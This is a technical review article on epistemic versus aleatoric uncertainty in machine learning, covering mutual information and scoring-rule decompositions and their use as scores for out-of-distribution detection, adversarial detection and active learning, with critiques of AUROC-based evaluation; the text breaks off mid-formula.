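# Epistemic uncertainty as a score: out-of-distribution detection, adversarial robustness, active learning, and what the numbers mean

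## What epistemic uncertainty is and how a model reports it

In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge and that more data could reduce. The rest, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and more data cannot reduce it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have developed many ways for a neural network to output a measure of epistemic uncertainty with each prediction. They use it mainly to detect inputs unlike the training data, to catch inputs altered to fool the model, and to decide which new examples are worth paying a person to label.

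A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories and attaches probabilities to its answers. In a neural classifier, these probabilities usually come from a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. For a photograph, the result might be 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) argues that the common reading of the 0.9 as the model's confidence is often a mistake. The paper sketches a two-class problem in which all the training data lie in a narrow band. Far outside the band, the fitted curve continues in the same direction, so the softmax gives probability 1 to a point unlike any in the training data.

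Intermediate probabilities also don't show which kind of uncertainty they reflect. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might reasonably assign one half to each answer in both cases. No realistic amount of study would improve the forecast for the coin, but looking up the word would answer the other question. The uncertainty is aleatoric for the coin and epistemic for the word, but the probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

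A single probability cannot show whether a learner is uncertain because the outcome is random or because the learner lacks knowledge. Let α be the probability that a certain coin lands heads. An informed learner knows that the coin is fair, so all of its belief sits on α = 1/2. An ignorant learner treats every α between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each learner predicts the next toss by averaging α over its beliefs. The informed learner gets 1/2, and the ignorant one gets ∫₀¹ α dα, which is also 1/2. Averaging hides the difference in their beliefs, which shows up once they see data. After ten heads in a row, the ignorant learner puts the probability of another head at 11/12, while the informed learner stays at 1/2.

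Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric matters when people can do something about it, but not for a simple bet. A US panel on earthquake hazards noted in *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press) that a rational person should bet the same way before a coin flip, when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and after it with the result still hidden, when the uncertainty is epistemic. Bayesian statisticians often use a similar argument to defend working with a single probability throughout. But people can often postpone a decision or learn more before making it. In *Reliable Classification*, Senge, Bösner and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis because she knows too little about the disease. She can consult the literature or ask a colleague first, which would be pointless if the uncertainty were pure chance.

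### Where the distinction comes from

The word "aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the pair to a 1975 book by the philosopher Ian Hacking, who separated probability as a stable frequency from probability as a degree of belief. Risk analysts then used this distinction. One early case was the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American nuclear waste repository whose safety assessment had to cover 10,000 years. According to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, the analysts distinguished disruptions that might occur at the site by chance from their own uncertainty about many of the inputs to their calculations.

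In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller sees none. The classification therefore depends on the modeller and the model, as the earthquake panel had already found. An analyst can treat earthquakes near a site as random events, or as the product of particular faults whose positions and stresses are largely unknown. Total uncertainty is about the same under either model, but far more of it is epistemic under the fault model.

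In machine learning too, two classes that overlap when the data record only one feature may separate cleanly once a second is added, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate. The extra feature removes aleatoric uncertainty but adds epistemic uncertainty, since the larger model needs more data to fit. An epistemic value therefore depends on the model and its features as well as the input. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention for this reason in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

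*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) credits Senge and colleagues with bringing the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty into machine learning in 2014. Their method handles two-class problems, and they tried it on data about patients with chest pain. It rates how plausible each class is. A class is plausible if some model that fits the data well gives it a high probability. When both classes are plausible, the uncertainty is epistemic, because models that fit the data well can confidently contradict one another. When neither class is plausible, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because every model that fits well gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities.

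Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, brought the distinction into deep learning, using networks that label each pixel of an image or estimate its depth. They used "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for physicists, gives this narrower meaning as the usual one in the field.

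The survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, published in a journal in 2021, made the distinction widely known and describes a kind of uncertainty that the narrower meaning leaves out. A learner picks one model from a family, such as all the networks of a given design. It may pick the wrong one because it has too little data, which the survey calls approximation uncertainty. The family may also contain no good model, and this model uncertainty is so hard to quantify that most work ignores it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think ignoring it is often tolerable for neural networks, which are flexible enough to represent almost any relationship. Still, the methods below mostly measure uncertainty about which model in a chosen family is best.

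### How a network produces a spread of predictions

A single probability vector cannot show ignorance, so most methods produce many. The result is a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions. Suppose five networks trained for the same task process two photographs. For the first, every network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5. For the second, the five probabilities are 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The average is 0.5 both times, but the networks consistently predict that the first photograph could be either animal, while their predictions for the second conflict. Researchers take that disagreement as the sign of epistemic uncertainty.

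Bayesian statistics offers the most principled way to obtain such a spread. The modeller starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights that ignores the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give a posterior, p(w | D), which favours the weight settings w that explain the data well. Each setting drawn from the posterior is a complete network with its own prediction p(y | x, w) for an input x. Together these predictions form the second-order distribution, and their average is the model's final answer:

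p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the predictions converge.

Researchers can compute this posterior exactly only for the simplest networks. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and fits that distribution as closely to the posterior as possible. Using independent Gaussians doubles the number of parameters to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of weight settings that in the limit follows the true posterior, but it requires a lot of computation. Gillis and Trappenberg report that when researchers used this method to get a reference posterior, the approximations that need less computation often differed from it substantially.

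The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. It measures how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights and fits a Gaussian centred on those weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is nearly flat. Sampling weights from it gives a spread of predictions. Practitioners usually apply the method only to the last layer to limit the computation.

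Monte Carlo dropout is even simpler to implement. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step to keep the network from fitting the training data too closely. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, passed the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, and used the variation among the outputs to measure uncertainty. They also proved that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a type of probabilistic model.

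In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) questioned the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, because a sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data and engineers often set the dropout rate without using the data. They found it more natural to see dropout as an average over many overlapping networks, and reasoned that if averaging is why dropout works, one might as well train separate networks and average them.

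A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks of the same design, with five as the recommended default. Each network starts from different random weights and goes through the whole training set in a different random order. The older practice of giving each network its own random resample made results worse, plausibly because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights are enough to make the networks differ because training can end in many different solutions that fit the data about equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, though they are among the methods that need the most computation to run. Because the ensemble has no explicit prior or posterior, it is less clear what the spread of its predictions estimates.

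Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output the second-order distribution directly. For classification, the network usually outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors. One pass through the network then gives the whole distribution, without an ensemble or a posterior over weights.

Some single-pass methods do not use a second-order distribution. A trained network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its position in feature space, and similar inputs tend to land near each other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) describes several methods that turn this position into a score. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures how close an input lies to centres learned during training. The Mahalanobis method fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features after training,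 and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) combines a similar density with a constraint on the network meant to keep distances in feature space informative. These scores take little compute, but they measure how unusual an input is and do not compare rival predictions.

The methods that do produce a spread of predictions must then condense it into a single number, because practical decisions usually require one. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of doing this. The most common choice for the epistemic part of the uncertainty is mutual information, which grows as the individual predictions disagree more.

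### What people use the number for

Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, such as an X-ray sent to a network trained on photographs of animals. The detector computes the epistemic uncertainty for each input and flags those above a threshold. The system can then pass flagged inputs to a person. In Gal and Ghahramani's example, a post office might do this with a letter whose zip code the sorting machine cannot read. Kendall and Gal argued that detection requires epistemic uncertainty because aleatoric uncertainty alone does not identify out-of-distribution inputs.

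An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. An altered image may look identical to the original to a person. The fast gradient sign method, a simple way to create one, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that does. Researchers who use epistemic uncertainty as a defence hope that the training data do not determine the answer for such an input, so that its epistemic uncertainty is high and a threshold can catch it.

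Active learning uses a model's scores to choose which examples to label next. Unlabelled examples are often plentiful while labels are expensive, as when only a radiologist can supply them. The model scores every example in the unlabelled pool, a person labels the highest-scoring ones, and training resumes with the enlarged dataset. Epistemic uncertainty is an attractive score for this purpose because it is by definition the part of the uncertainty that more data could reduce. An image so blurred that experts disagree about it has high aleatoric uncertainty, and one more label for it would improve the model little.

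Out-of-distribution detection, adversarial robustness and active learning all use the uncertainty score to rank inputs. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, observe that most authors use epistemic measures as scoring functions to get good results on these tasks, and do not intend to interpret them further. The tasks do not require further interpretation, since a detector works if unfamiliar inputs tend to receive higher scores than familiar ones, whatever the scores are. A score of 0.2 is then high or low only relative to the scores the same model gives other inputs, and few papers examine whether it means anything more.

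## From a spread of predictions to one number

The most common way to condense a spread of predictions into one number uses entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is under a given set of probabilities. If a prediction p gives class k the probability p_k, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Log loss penalizes a forecaster by −log₂ p_k for giving probability p_k to the class that occurs. Entropy is therefore the forecaster's expected log loss if the forecast probabilities are correct.

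### The entropy decomposition

Suppose M networks make predictions p_1, …, p_M for an input, and let p̄ be their average. The entropy of p̄ is the total uncertainty. Write p_mk for the probability that network m gives to class k. Since p̄_k is the average of these probabilities over the networks,

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂ p̄_k

Adding and subtracting log₂ p_mk inside the sum splits it in two:

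H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

Here KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log₂(p_k / q_k) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from predicting q when outcomes follow p. The first term is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the second is the mutual information. Researchers use the first as the aleatoric part and the second as the epistemic part.

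Both photographs in the earlier example have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, because the average prediction for each is 0.5. When all five networks predict 0.5, the expected entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. When their predictions range from 0.05 to 0.95, the expected entropy and the mutual information are each about half a bit.

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) explains mutual information as the amount we would expect to learn about the model's weights from seeing the label. If every plausible setting of the weights gives the same prediction, the label cannot help us tell them apart. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the average amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if we learned the right weights. Active learning relies on the first interpretation, and work on predictive uncertainty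 relies on the second.

The total entropy is the sum of two parts, one of which is mutual information. Neither part can be negative, so mutual information cannot exceed the total. Smith and Gal point out that a confident average prediction therefore guarantees a low epistemic score.

### The same idea with other losses

The argument also works with losses other than the log loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, use a family of measures, one for each proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts, and it is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe.

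Let L(q, p) be the average loss from predicting q when outcomes follow p. The learner does not know the true distribution, so the calculation treats each network's prediction in turn as the truth:

- total uncertainty = (1/M) Σ_m L(p̄, p_m)
- aleatoric uncertainty = (1/M) Σ_m L(p_m, p_m)
- epistemic uncertainty = the difference between them

Total uncertainty is the loss the learner expects from predicting the average. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain if someone revealed the true distribution first. Epistemic uncertainty is then the loss the learner expects to save by finding out the true distribution, which makes it an estimate of regret, the loss in excess of the best possible predictor's. Three common losses give three versions:

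| Loss | Penalty for predicting q when class y occurs | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −log₂ q_y | (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄), the mutual information |
| Brier | squared distance between q and a prediction that is certain of y | (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k (p_mk − p̄_k)² |
| Zero-one | 0 if y is the most probable class under q, otherwise 1 | (1/M) Σ_m (max_k p_mk − p_mc), where c is the most probable class under p̄ |

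The zero-one loss depends only on which class has the highest predicted probability. Its epistemic version is zero whenever that class is the same for all the networks, even if its probability is 0.51 in one and 0.99 in another. As far as Hofman and colleagues know, nobody in machine learning had used this version before.

A small example shows how much the choice of loss can matter. Two networks each classify two inputs, A and B, into two classes. They predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.40) for A, and (0.55, 0.45) and (0.40, 0.60) for B.

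| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | (0.795, 0.205) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| Total entropy | 0.732 bits | 0.998 bits |
| Expected entropy | 0.526 bits | 0.982 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.206 bits | 0.016 bits |
| Brier version | 0.076 | 0.011 |
| Zero-one version | 0 | 0.05 |

Mutual information is more than ten times as high for A as for B, but the zero-one version ranks B higher. On input A, both networks favour the first class, so learning which is right would improve the probabilities a lot but not change the chosen class. On input B, the average favours the second class by a small margin. If the first network is right, that choice is wrong 55% of the time, while choosing the first class would be wrong 45% of the time, so the avoidable loss is 0.10. If the second network is right, the choice is already the best one. Knowing which network is right would therefore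 reduce the loss by 0.05 on average.

The choice of loss therefore determines which measure of epistemic uncertainty is used to sort inputs. An insurer who sets prices from the probabilities has reason to look at A first, while someone who only needs the right label has reason to look at B. Hofman and colleagues argue that the measure should suit the task, and in their experiments different versions did best on different tasks.

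### Variance as an approximation

Several early papers skipped entropy and used the variance of the class probabilities across dropout passes. Smith and Gal call this somewhat ad hoc and offer a reason why it works. They write mutual information as

Σ_k [ (1/M) Σ_m p_mk log p_mk − p̄_k log p̄_k ]

and replace log p with p − 1, the start of its series expansion around p = 1. Each p log p becomes p² − p. The linear terms cancel because the individual probabilities average to p̄_k, which leaves

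Σ_k [ (1/M) Σ_m p_mk² − p̄_k² ]

This is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. It approximates mutual information, and it is also exactly the scoring-rule measure of epistemic uncertainty when the rule is the Brier score.

The replacement of log p is accurate only when p is close to 1. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy around the average prediction instead and get

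mutual information ≈ ½ Σ_k Var_k / p̄_k

where Var_k is the variance of class k's probability. Both approximations use natural logarithms and so come out in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. On input B the exact value is 0.0113 nats, and both formulas reproduce it to within about 1%, because with two classes they coincide when the average is 0.5. On input A the exact value is 0.143 nats. Smith and Gal's sum gives only 0.076, and the weighted formula gives 0.117.

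The weights matter most for rare classes. A class with an average probability of 0.01 cannot have a variance much above 0.01, however strongly the networks disagree about it. Dividing by the average probability compensates for this limit. But the weighted approximation becomes unreliable when a class's average probability is near zero and a few networks give it a much higher probability than the rest, so Toure and Stephens also check the skewness of the predictions.

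Their formula also assigns each class a share of the epistemic uncertainty. These shares can be useful when some mistakes are worse than others, as in grading photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Toure and Stephens tested rules for passing on uncertain images instead of using the network's grade, and measured how often the network classified a dangerous case as safe among the remaining images. A rule that used only the dangerous grades' shares reduced their summary measure of this risk by 34.7% compared with one that used mutual information.

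### Pseudo-counts

For K classes, an evidential network outputs positive numbers α_1, …, α_K, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution whose density at a probability vector θ is proportional to the product of the terms θ_k^(α_k − 1). The parameters are called pseudo-counts because, under Bayes' rule, observing one more example of class k raises α_k by 1 and leaves the other parameters unchanged.

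The ignorant learner in the earlier coin example starts with pseudo-counts of (1, 1), which make every probability of heads equally likely. After ten heads it has (11, 1). The average prediction for class k is α_k / α_0, where α_k is the pseudo-count for that class and α_0 is the sum of all the pseudo-counts, so the average prediction for heads is 11/12, as before. The proportions of the pseudo-counts determine the average prediction, and their sum determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around it. Pseudo-counts of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an average of one half, but the mutual information is 0.28 bits with (1, 1) and 0.007 bits with (50, 50).

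The variance of class k's probability under a Dirichlet distribution is p̄_k(1 − p̄_k)/(α_0 + 1). Putting this into Toure and Stephens's formula gives a mutual information of about (K − 1)/(2(α_0 + 1)) nats, as long as no pseudo-count is very small. This approximation doesn't depend on the average prediction, so pseudo-counts of (90, 10) and (50, 50) both give 0.007 bits. For a Dirichlet output, ranking inputs by mutual information is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by how small their total pseudo-count α_0 is. A network computes that total from the input, not by counting training examples, so a total of 100 need not correspond to 100 of them.

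### Is mutual information an amount of ignorance?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics of the entropy decomposition but doubt that its parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and find that mutual information lacks several.

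A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing, which a uniform belief usually represents. For a coin with an unknown probability of heads, a uniform belief has a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but the decomposition counts only 0.28 bits as epistemic and the other 0.72 as aleatoric. The maximum epistemic value of 1 bit belongs to a learner who knows much more, because they are sure that the coin always lands on the same side and are only unsure which, with heads and tails equally likely. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

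Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that the behaviour is correct for the log loss. The epistemic part depends on how far the candidate predictions lie from their average, and that distance is greatest when the candidates are two opposite certainties. One toss would also show a learner with that belief which candidate is right, while a learner with the uniform belief would still be unsure about the coin afterwards.

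Another of the properties supports the reply. Wimmer and colleagues require that epistemic uncertainty rise, or at least not fall, when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Replacing each possible probability α in the uniform belief with 1 (with probability α) or 0 (otherwise) keeps the mean at one half and produces the belief in two opposite certainties. If more spread must mean more epistemic uncertainty, that belief has to score higher than the uniform one, so no measure can satisfy both requirements.

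The 2022 paper is mistaken in stating that mutual information violates the spread requirement too. Its example moves the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, and mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who were among its authors, later showed that spreading a belief around a fixed mean never lowers mutual information or any other epistemic measure from a strictly proper loss.

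Wimmer and colleagues also want epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a belief shifts without changing width, but mutual information changes. They report 0.04 bits for a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one between 0.45 and 0.85. The exact integrals are 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the change for this pair is much smaller than reported. The effect grows near the edge, where a uniform belief between 0.6 and 1.0 gives 0.068 bits.

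Alamri and colleagues answer that this requirement restricts the choice of loss. Log loss penalizes a given gap in probability more near 0 or 1 than near one half, while squared loss penalizes it equally everywhere. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses the variance of each class's probability, which stays the same when a belief moves. However, this variance is insensitive to rare classes, a problem Toure and Stephens set out to correct.

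This defence makes mutual information coherent, but it means we can no longer read it as a general amount of ignorance. Someone who thinks one of the two networks is right, and that each is equally likely to be, would expect learning which one to reduce their log loss on input A by 0.206 bits. A different loss gives a different number, and for inputs A and B it also gives a different order.

Requiring the two parts to sum to the total raises a separate problem. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a learner that has seen no data should have the highest possible total uncertainty and the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. If the two maximums are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for a fair coin. The entropy decomposition avoids this result only by giving the learner 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. That figure is the learner's guess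 about how random the coin will turn out to be, and it is too high for a coin with two heads, which has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.

The same dependence on what the learner knows shows up in trained networks. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and averaged the uncertainties over the test images on a scale from 0 to 1:

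| Share of training data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Aleatoric uncertainty fell by more than nine tenths in this experiment, though more data should not change it. Epistemic uncertainty rose when the training data doubled from 1% to 2%. Networks trained on very little data tend to fit badly, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this comes from the entropy formulas and how much from the networks. The epistemic value also depends heavily on the method used to produce the spread. With 1% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average was 0.77 for a Laplace approximation and 0.02 for a deep ensemble. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and presents as a theorem that the mutual-information measure is inconsistent with the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible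 part.

### Comparing networks with each other

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, have a different complaint. Mutual information compares each network with the average prediction, and in their view this wrongly lets the average stand in for the true distribution. There may be no plausible network that predicts anything like the average. On input A, for instance, the average is 0.795 while the networks predict 0.99 and 0.60. They propose comparing every network with every other:

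(1/M²) Σ_m Σ_n KL(p_m ‖ p_n)

This expected pairwise divergence equals the mutual information plus a second term, the average of KL(p̄ ‖ p_m), so it is never smaller than the mutual information. It ranked unusual images better than mutual information did in seven of the eight comparisons that Schweighofer and colleagues ran.

Under the scoring-rule view, both measures seem legitimate. In KL(p_m ‖ p̄), network m's prediction serves as the true distribution and the average as the forecast, so mutual information is the expected excess loss from reporting the average. The pairwise version is the expected excess loss from reporting the prediction of one network picked at random.

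Alamri and colleagues prove that the pairwise value is about twice the mutual information when the predictions are close together. On input B it is 0.033 bits, almost exactly twice the mutual information. On input A, where the predictions are further apart, it is 0.59 bits, nearly three times the mutual information. It becomes infinite if one network gives zero probability to a class that another gives a positive probability. It therefore doesn't meet the objection about ignorance, since it is 0.72 bits for the uniform belief about a coin and infinite for the belief in two opposite certainties. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an alternative that cannot exceed 1 bit, the pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two predictions with their midpoint. However, it responds less strongly to disagreement, and like any pairwise measure it needs computation that grows with the square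 of the number of networks.

All of these measures depend only on how the predictions differ from one another. If five networks all give a class the probability 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5, each measure is zero. Alamri and colleagues propose a decomposition that includes this error as a third term, the bias, which is the divergence between the average prediction and the truth. Nobody can compute the bias from the ensemble alone. Alamri and colleagues leave it out of epistemic uncertainty, but Jimenez and colleagues, whose 2026 position paper they discuss, count it as a reducible part of epistemic uncertainty that current methods miss.

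## What a score needs in order to be useful, and what a quantity needs

Different epistemic measures can give very different values for the same input. The differences need not matter for tasks such as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because most authors use the values there only as scores, as Jürgens and colleagues observed.

A score in this sense only ranks inputs or places them above or below a threshold. When the number is read as a quantity, its size also has meaning. For example, 0.4 could mean twice as much uncertainty as 0.2.

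### Rescaling changes the numbers but not the ranking

The standard measure of success in OOD detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For m OOD inputs with scores u_i and n in-distribution inputs with scores v_j,

AUROC = (1/mn) Σ_i Σ_j c(u_i, v_j)

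where c is 1 if u_i is larger than v_j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The scores enter this formula only through comparisons. If g is a strictly increasing function, g(u) exceeds g(v) exactly when u exceeds v, so replacing every score s with g(s) leaves the AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, the k highest-scoring examples in an active-learning pool stay the same.

Suppose two familiar inputs score 0.02 and 0.05, and an unfamiliar one scores 0.40:

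| Scale | Familiar | Familiar | Unfamiliar | AUROC | Flagged at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1 | the unfamiliar input |
| Square root | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1 | all three |
| Divided by ten | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 1 | none |

The unfamiliar input ranks highest on every scale. A fixed threshold gives different results on different scales, so anyone who rescales the scores must rescale the threshold too. The rescaling function also has to be strictly increasing, because a function that creates ties can change the AUROC, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) points out. Rounding these three scores to whole numbers would make them all 0 and reduce the AUROC to 0.5.

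This invariance lets researchers compare methods with unrelated outputs, such as pseudo-counts and distances in feature space. It also means that a high AUROC is no evidence that the numbers are the right size. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) rescaled probabilities for the steps of AI agents' task runs in five ways, one of which squeezed them all between 0.4 and 0.6. Three ranking metrics were identical each time, while a logarithmic score of the probabilities varied by 5.7 nats. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2019) concludes from the invariance that the AUROC measures a predictor's potential, and that other methods are needed to measure the predictor's actual value in an application.

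A large gap between average scores doesn't guarantee a good ranking. When Toure and Stephens tested epistemic measures on hospital records, the variance measure had the largest ratio of average OOD score to average in-distribution score, at 1.71, but the lowest AUROC of the epistemic measures, at 0.778.

AUROC is perfect whenever some threshold separates the two groups, even if the gap is so narrow that a small error in placing the threshold would ruin the detector. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, propose a metric that rewards wide gaps. It averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and lower values are better. They acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes the metric. For the three scores above, it is 0.32 on the original scale and 0.28 after taking square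 roots, although the decisions are the same if the threshold is rescaled too.

### Why researchers judge the scores by tasks

Researchers rely on ranking tasks largely because they cannot observe the true epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 for a photograph labeled "cat". If the true probability is also 0.7, the network's regret is zero. If the photograph certainly shows a cat, the regret under log loss is 0.51 bits. The label is compatible with both cases. Averaging the loss over many photographs gives the network's total loss, but doesn't show how much of it better knowledge would remove. Paplhám and colleagues give this as the reason the field relies on surrogate tasks, and Hofman and colleagues similarly cite the lack of an observable baseline.

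The surrogate tasks have observable answers. In OOD detection, researchers know which dataset each image came from. In adversarial detection, they know which images they altered. In active learning, they can retrain the model and measure its accuracy. Good results on a task show that a score is useful for that task, but they support it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that the task's target is related to epistemic uncertainty.

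### What a ranking still assumes

If we use a measure only as a score, we don't have to say what a value of 0.2 means, but we still make several assumptions. The most basic is that the measure ranks inputs in the order the task requires. Paplhám and colleagues show that the ideal score differs from task to task. For OOD detection, it is the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density at the input, which doesn't depend on the labels.

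Scores must also be comparable across different kinds of input. Suppose a hospital has two scanners. Images from the old one score 0.10 if familiar and 0.40 if unfamiliar, while images from the new one score 0.02 and 0.05. The AUROC is 1 for each scanner alone but only 0.75 for the pooled images, because an unfamiliar image from the new scanner scores lower than a familiar one from the old scanner. Multiplying only the new scanner's scores by ten would raise the pooled AUROC to 1. The invariance described above therefore holds only when every input gets the same rescaling.

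*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) found this problem in real scores when comparing 35 uncertainty methods on a language model's answers to four sets of questions. In 66 comparisons, one method beat another on every set separately but lost to it on some mixture of the sets. Giving each method's scores the same distribution on every set removed all 66 reversals.

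The same difficulty arises between the classes of a single dataset. In conformal prediction, a model outputs a set of possible labels, using a threshold chosen so that the set contains the true label at a target rate. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) set one threshold for 90% coverage across a group of ImageNet classes. In the worst class, the sets contained the true label only about half the time, and using four different scores barely helped. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance for Known and Novel Anomalies* (2026) reports a similar problem with an OOD score for microscope images of tissue. A threshold meant to accept 99% of all known tissue worked for healthy tissue but rejected many images of abnormalities the model already knew. The paper's remedy was to set a separate threshold for each predicted class.

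A deployed detector also needs a threshold that works on new data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) set thresholds on training data for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the rate on test data from the same nominal source was 19.4%. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave the intended 10%, but this works only while the inputs in deployment resemble the held-out data.

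The miss rate is harder to control, because it depends on unfamiliar inputs that the developer may never have seen. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fixed one threshold for ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4% of the OOD images from one dataset, 11% from another and 51% from a third. Many benchmarks use a new threshold for each OOD dataset, which hides this variation.

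The common benchmark figure FPR@95 makes the problem worse because it has two meanings. Some papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class, set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of them, and report the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags. Others treat familiar inputs as the positive class, set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them, and report the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. Only the second threshold can be set without OOD examples.

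A useful ranking should also survive retraining. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define a score's reliability as the share of the differences between examples that would reappear if the model were retrained with a new random seed. They studied two scores for how hard a training image is. These are not epistemic scores, but both kinds of score come from training runs that vary in the same way. Within some of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the estimated reliability after averaging two runs was close to zero or negative, so the order of the images within those classes was mostly noise.

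Even with a fixed network, detectors that compare inputs with stored reference examples depend on which examples they store. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, redrew the reference set 200 times and recorded the standard deviation T of each input's score. If the score s varies roughly normally, the probability that the input ends up on the other side of a threshold t is

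Φ(−|s − t| / T)

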